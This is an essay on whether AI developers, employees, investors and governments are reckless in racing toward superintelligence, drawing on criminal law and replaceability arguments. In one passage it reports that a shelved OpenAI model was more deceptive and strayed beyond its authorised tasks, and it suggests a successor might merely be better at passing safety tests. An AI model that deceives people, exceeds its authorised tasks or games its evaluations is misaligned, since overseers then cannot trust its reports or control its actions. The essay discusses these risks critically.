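People can be legally at fault for harm they didn't mean to cause. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many American states have drawn on, defines a reckless person as someone who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is negligent, which is less serious.

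Awareness is the easiest part to establish. Häggström points out that in 2023 Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI. Häggström concludes that they can't claim ignorance.

Some people suspect that such warnings are advertising. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that this is demonstrably false, because the concerns are decades old and predate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In his testimony, on openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, but he thinks they are desperate because they are a few years away from building something that scares them. The age of the concerns doesn't prove that any particular executive shares them, but people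 can reasonably assume that an executive who has signed a warning believes it.

Under this part of the test, an executive who warns the public supplies evidence against himself, while one who dismisses the danger can say that he never believed in it and was at worst negligent. Courts can partly correct for this, since they often treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it. Even so, it would be perverse to blame people more for speaking openly about the danger than for refusing to look into it.

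The best evidence that developers don't disregard the risk is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the release, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A company indifferent to danger would not have given up a flagship product in the middle of a race. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

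The same episode also counts against OpenAI, because it shows that the company's methods can produce a model that its own staff consider unfit for release. Its leaders can't later say they had no warning, since they wrote the standard and judged whether the model met it. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company may have fixed the faults or trained a model that was better at passing the tests, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

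The law sets no minimum probability for a substantial risk. A one-in-six chance of death in Russian roulette is clearly enough, and a much smaller chance can be enough if the possible harm is greater or the reason for taking the risk is worse. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would surely qualify. The systems on sale today probably don't pose a substantial risk, if METR is right that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

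The companies still working towards superintelligence are a little like a man who keeps drinking at a party although he knows he will drive home. No single glass endangers anyone, but by the time he reaches his car he may no longer be fit to decide whether to drive, and we blame him partly for having put himself in that position. A company that has borrowed and spent hundreds of billions of dollars to reach superintelligence may likewise be a poor judge of whether to release one.

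The most disputed part of the test is whether the risk is justified. A developer can point to the lives a superintelligence might save but, unlike a surgeon, hasn't asked for the consent of the people put at risk. Most developers also argue that stopping would not make anyone safer, because somebody else would go ahead, perhaps with less care. If that is true, they may add little to the risk or even reduce it.

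A developer might also say that it behaves no worse than its competitors, so it can't be deviating grossly from the normal standard. An American court rejected a similar excuse in 1932, in a civil negligence case. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, held that a whole industry can be too slow to take precautions.

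Blame does not require the catastrophe to happen. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly putting another person in danger of death is an offence even if nobody gets hurt, as when someone fires a gun into a crowd and misses. A developer who took an unjustifiable risk with everyone's life by releasing a superintelligence would likewise have acted recklessly at the moment of release, whether the machine turned out benign or killed everyone.

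### The defence that someone else would build it

Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". If that is so, a company that drops out changes only who builds the superintelligence. Politicians use the same reasoning to defend selling weapons to oppressive regimes. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, because it assumes that the sale leaves the victims no worse off than they would otherwise have been. He argues that it often fails because the sales do make them worse off.

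The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist accepts that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that if he refuses, someone else will do it. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer, since somebody else can always be found to take the job. Yet he thinks the argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

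Glover starts by separating acts that make no difference from acts that make a small one. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are sitting down to lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each instead takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit has now noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers still have no lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

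If a candidate wins an election by a thousand votes, one more vote for her changes nothing, because there is a sharp line between winning and losing. Glover therefore asks whether the harm comes in degrees or all at once. Releasing a superintelligence might kill everyone or no one, which looks like the election. But the probability of disaster and the date of the release both come in degrees, and a single company can shift either.

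Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies are racing to build a superintelligence that currently has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If one company withdrew, the launch would come 30 days later. The extra month of research would cut the risk by about 0.16 percentage points, which means 13 million fewer expected deaths. About 5 million people would die during that month, and a successful launch might have saved them all. But the launch has only an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, so the delay loses at most 4 million lives in expectation. By staying in the race, the company therefore adds about 9 million expected deaths.

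That comes to about 210 per minute. An engineer whose work brings the launch forward by one minute may seem to have done something negligible, but on these figures it is as bad in expectation as bringing down an airliner. If the risk were already below about 7 per cent, the level at which waiting no longer saves lives overall at today's death rate, the same engineer would be doing good.

Glover also looks at side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can do useful research instead, which his replacement probably wouldn't have done. His refusal may make his colleagues think, and he can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job while privately disapproving, he may get used to lying. Glover calls self-reinforcing effects spirals, as when people desert a party because others have deserted it. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance that one company's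 withdrawal would start a spiral ending in an agreement that cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, that chance alone would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

Side effects don't always settle the matter. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family to support and no other job prospects, whose refusal nobody would notice. Pomona College's student guide *Making No Difference* (2021) explains Glover's view that an act which really makes no difference isn't wrong. Many people would disagree. If two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made a difference to whether he lived, but both are murderers. Parfit used a case like this to argue that we should ask what people do together as well as what each of them changes.

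For employees, the argument also depends on how companies hire. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If the next applicant would have saved nine, she saves only one more. By the same logic, if she becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, the climate is no worse off than if someone else had taken the job, and she can give her salary away. MacAskill limits this argument to careers he calls morally controversial, such as work for an arms company, and doesn't extend it to reprehensible ones, such as that of a hit man or a concentration camp guard. Critics and defenders of jobs at AI companies are roughly arguing about which group those jobs belong to.

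The premise that someone else would do the work anyway now looks weaker. Benjamin Todd's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, used to promote the idea, but Todd (2015) says in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* that employers often leave a skilled job unfilled when someone turns it down. Kuhn adds in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms have no fixed number of posts and hire every qualified person they can find, so a new recruit takes nobody's place. If the AI companies hire top researchers in this way, a researcher who joins one speeds up its work and can't say that the work would have happened anyway.

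### The defence that careful developers should lead

A stronger defence is that someone will build a superintelligence, so it had better be us. In the example of the five companies, suppose that the company thinking of leaving has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, and that its machine would be one percentage point less likely to kill everyone than a rival's. If it left, it would add 16 million expected deaths, more than the 9 million that the month's delay would prevent. An advantage of about 0.6 points would be enough to justify staying, so the defence can work even if the company is only slightly more careful than its rivals.

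But every competitor can say the same, and most have. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but didn't trust DeepMind. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI then began because their founders didn't trust OpenAI. The founders may all have been sincere, but the result was four competitors instead of one.

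If five companies all believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. A company that notices this should trust its opinion of itself much less. If it is just as likely to be one point more dangerous than its rivals as one point safer, the 16 million disappears from the calculation and only the 9 million in favour of leaving remains. To restore the defence, it needs evidence that a rival's supporters would accept, such as outside audits.

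A company that justifies staying ahead as a way to be careful also has to act accordingly. It should give up some of its lead to take precautions, and Anthropic's six-week delay is modest evidence that Anthropic will. It should also be willing to lose to a better developer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. That is the right kind of promise, though OpenAI also decides when a rival deserves its help.

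Häggström thinks the race explains what the companies do but does not excuse it. He compares them to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better if they cooperated. The comparison may be too generous, because a player who defects gains something, whereas the winner of this race might die along with everyone else. Leaders who believe that have a strong reason to want an agreement. Krueger says they do want something to defuse the race but generally think nothing can. He thinks they are mistaken, because nobody can continue at near the present pace without huge numbers of computer chips, which governments could restrict.

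Governments use the race defence too. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises the United States Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They answer that America might lose a race, that the race might start a war, and that both countries might lose control of what they build. In their view, China doesn't yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, so an American sprint could prompt it to start. Even a careful winner might not stay ahead for long if spies could steal its work.

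### Dividing the blame

Blaming one person more doesn't mean blaming another less. If three men carry out a robbery together, we don't cut each man's prison sentence to a third. So executives can't reduce their own blame by pointing to investors, and junior staff don't escape it just because the executives deserve more.

Executives have the weakest excuses. They know the arguments, have spoken publicly about the danger, and decide what to train and when to release it. They are also hard to replace quickly. If their company took an unjustifiable risk, they would fit the description of reckless better than anyone else.

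A company's employees differ too much to be judged alike. A researcher who designs the training of a new model has a large effect on what it becomes and has probably read the arguments about misalignment, while a cook in the company canteen has little influence and no special reason to have thought about them. Someone who works on safety may lower the risk or may mainly make the company look responsible, and it can be hard for that person to tell which. Employees also have choices besides staying and leaving, such as refusing a particular task or telling regulators what they have seen.

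An investor's responsibility depends partly on whether the money reaches the company. A fund that gives an AI developer ten billion dollars to build a data centre helps get it built. A pensioner whose savings include a few of the same company's shares bought them from another shareholder, so the company received nothing. Large investors can also appoint directors and attach conditions to their money, so a backer who asks for faster growth and never asks about safety bears some responsibility for what follows.

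A government can't easily excuse itself by saying that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway, at least about companies on its own territory, because it can stop all of them at once. Jamieson's idea of "intervention-responsibility" fits this case well. Agents have this responsibility for a bad state of affairs if they could significantly reduce it without excessive cost, whether or not they helped cause it. A president who took office tomorrow would not be to blame for the race to build superintelligence but could have more of this responsibility than anyone who had started it. Jamieson leaves open how much cost is excessive. American officials would say that losing to China is too much, while Rendall and colleagues would reply that winning could be worse.

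Jamieson complained that writers on climate change had paid much attention to international bodies and very little to firms. Critics of AI tend to do the opposite, blaming chief executives more often than the ministers and members of Congress who could have restrained them.

### The dispute over laboratory staff

People who fear superintelligence have argued bitterly about how to regard those who help build it. One writer on the forum LessWrong called for the courage to describe them as evil. He wanted society to shame and ostracise everyone who works in, funds or defends the industry, and then to offer a way back to those who blow the whistle on their employers. He argued that otherwise nobody would believe the danger was real, because parents don't stay polite to someone who is threatening their children.

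An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable replied that most of his colleagues in the industry range from ordinary to deeply principled people. He thought working at an AI company required less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company. He believed his own work reduced the risk of extinction overall, but saw about a 25 per cent chance that it was a horrible mistake. The first writer found the comparison absurd, since tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and a superintelligence could kill 8 billion.

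The two were judging different things. The number of possible deaths affects how bad the act might be, but the employee was talking about the character of the person doing it. Someone who sincerely thinks he is preventing a disaster can have a good character and still help to cause one. Others took the middle position that most staff are guilty of negligence or wilful ignorance. The employee largely accepted this, though he thought most people would fail in the same way. A critic answered that most people don't fail this way, because they don't seek out work with so much power over others.

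The charge of negligence doesn't quite fit the employee, because negligent people haven't noticed the risk and he has estimated it. If his work makes everyone safer on balance, he is justified, like a surgeon who knows that the operation may fail. If a careful person in his position would have seen that it doesn't, he is closer to reckless. His salary makes his judgement harder to trust, even if he is honest, because people easily overlook reasons to leave a job they like.

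*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a later post on the same forum, argues that talk of enemies can increase the danger, because two groups that expect to have to destroy each other stop looking for arrangements that would suit them both. One commenter objected that nobody looks for a compromise with a mad scientist who performs life-threatening experiments on people without their consent. Another suggested "mass manslaughterer" as more accurate than "mass murderer". A third disliked calling people evil when they only disagree about the size of the risk.

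The suggestion about manslaughter is legally sound. Under the Model Penal Code, killing someone recklessly is normally manslaughter, and becomes murder only if the killer showed extreme indifference to human life. A researcher who loses sleep over the danger and argues for delay isn't indifferent. It is harder to deny that someone is indifferent if he expects a substantial chance that everyone will die and goes ahead for the money.

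Whether to say so in public is a separate question. During the argument about evil, someone brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. An OpenAI employee who works on alignment and lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust called the comparison abhorrent and said it made him less willing to talk to the people who drew it. He is one of the people his critics most need to persuade, though his reaction doesn't show that they are wrong about the risk.
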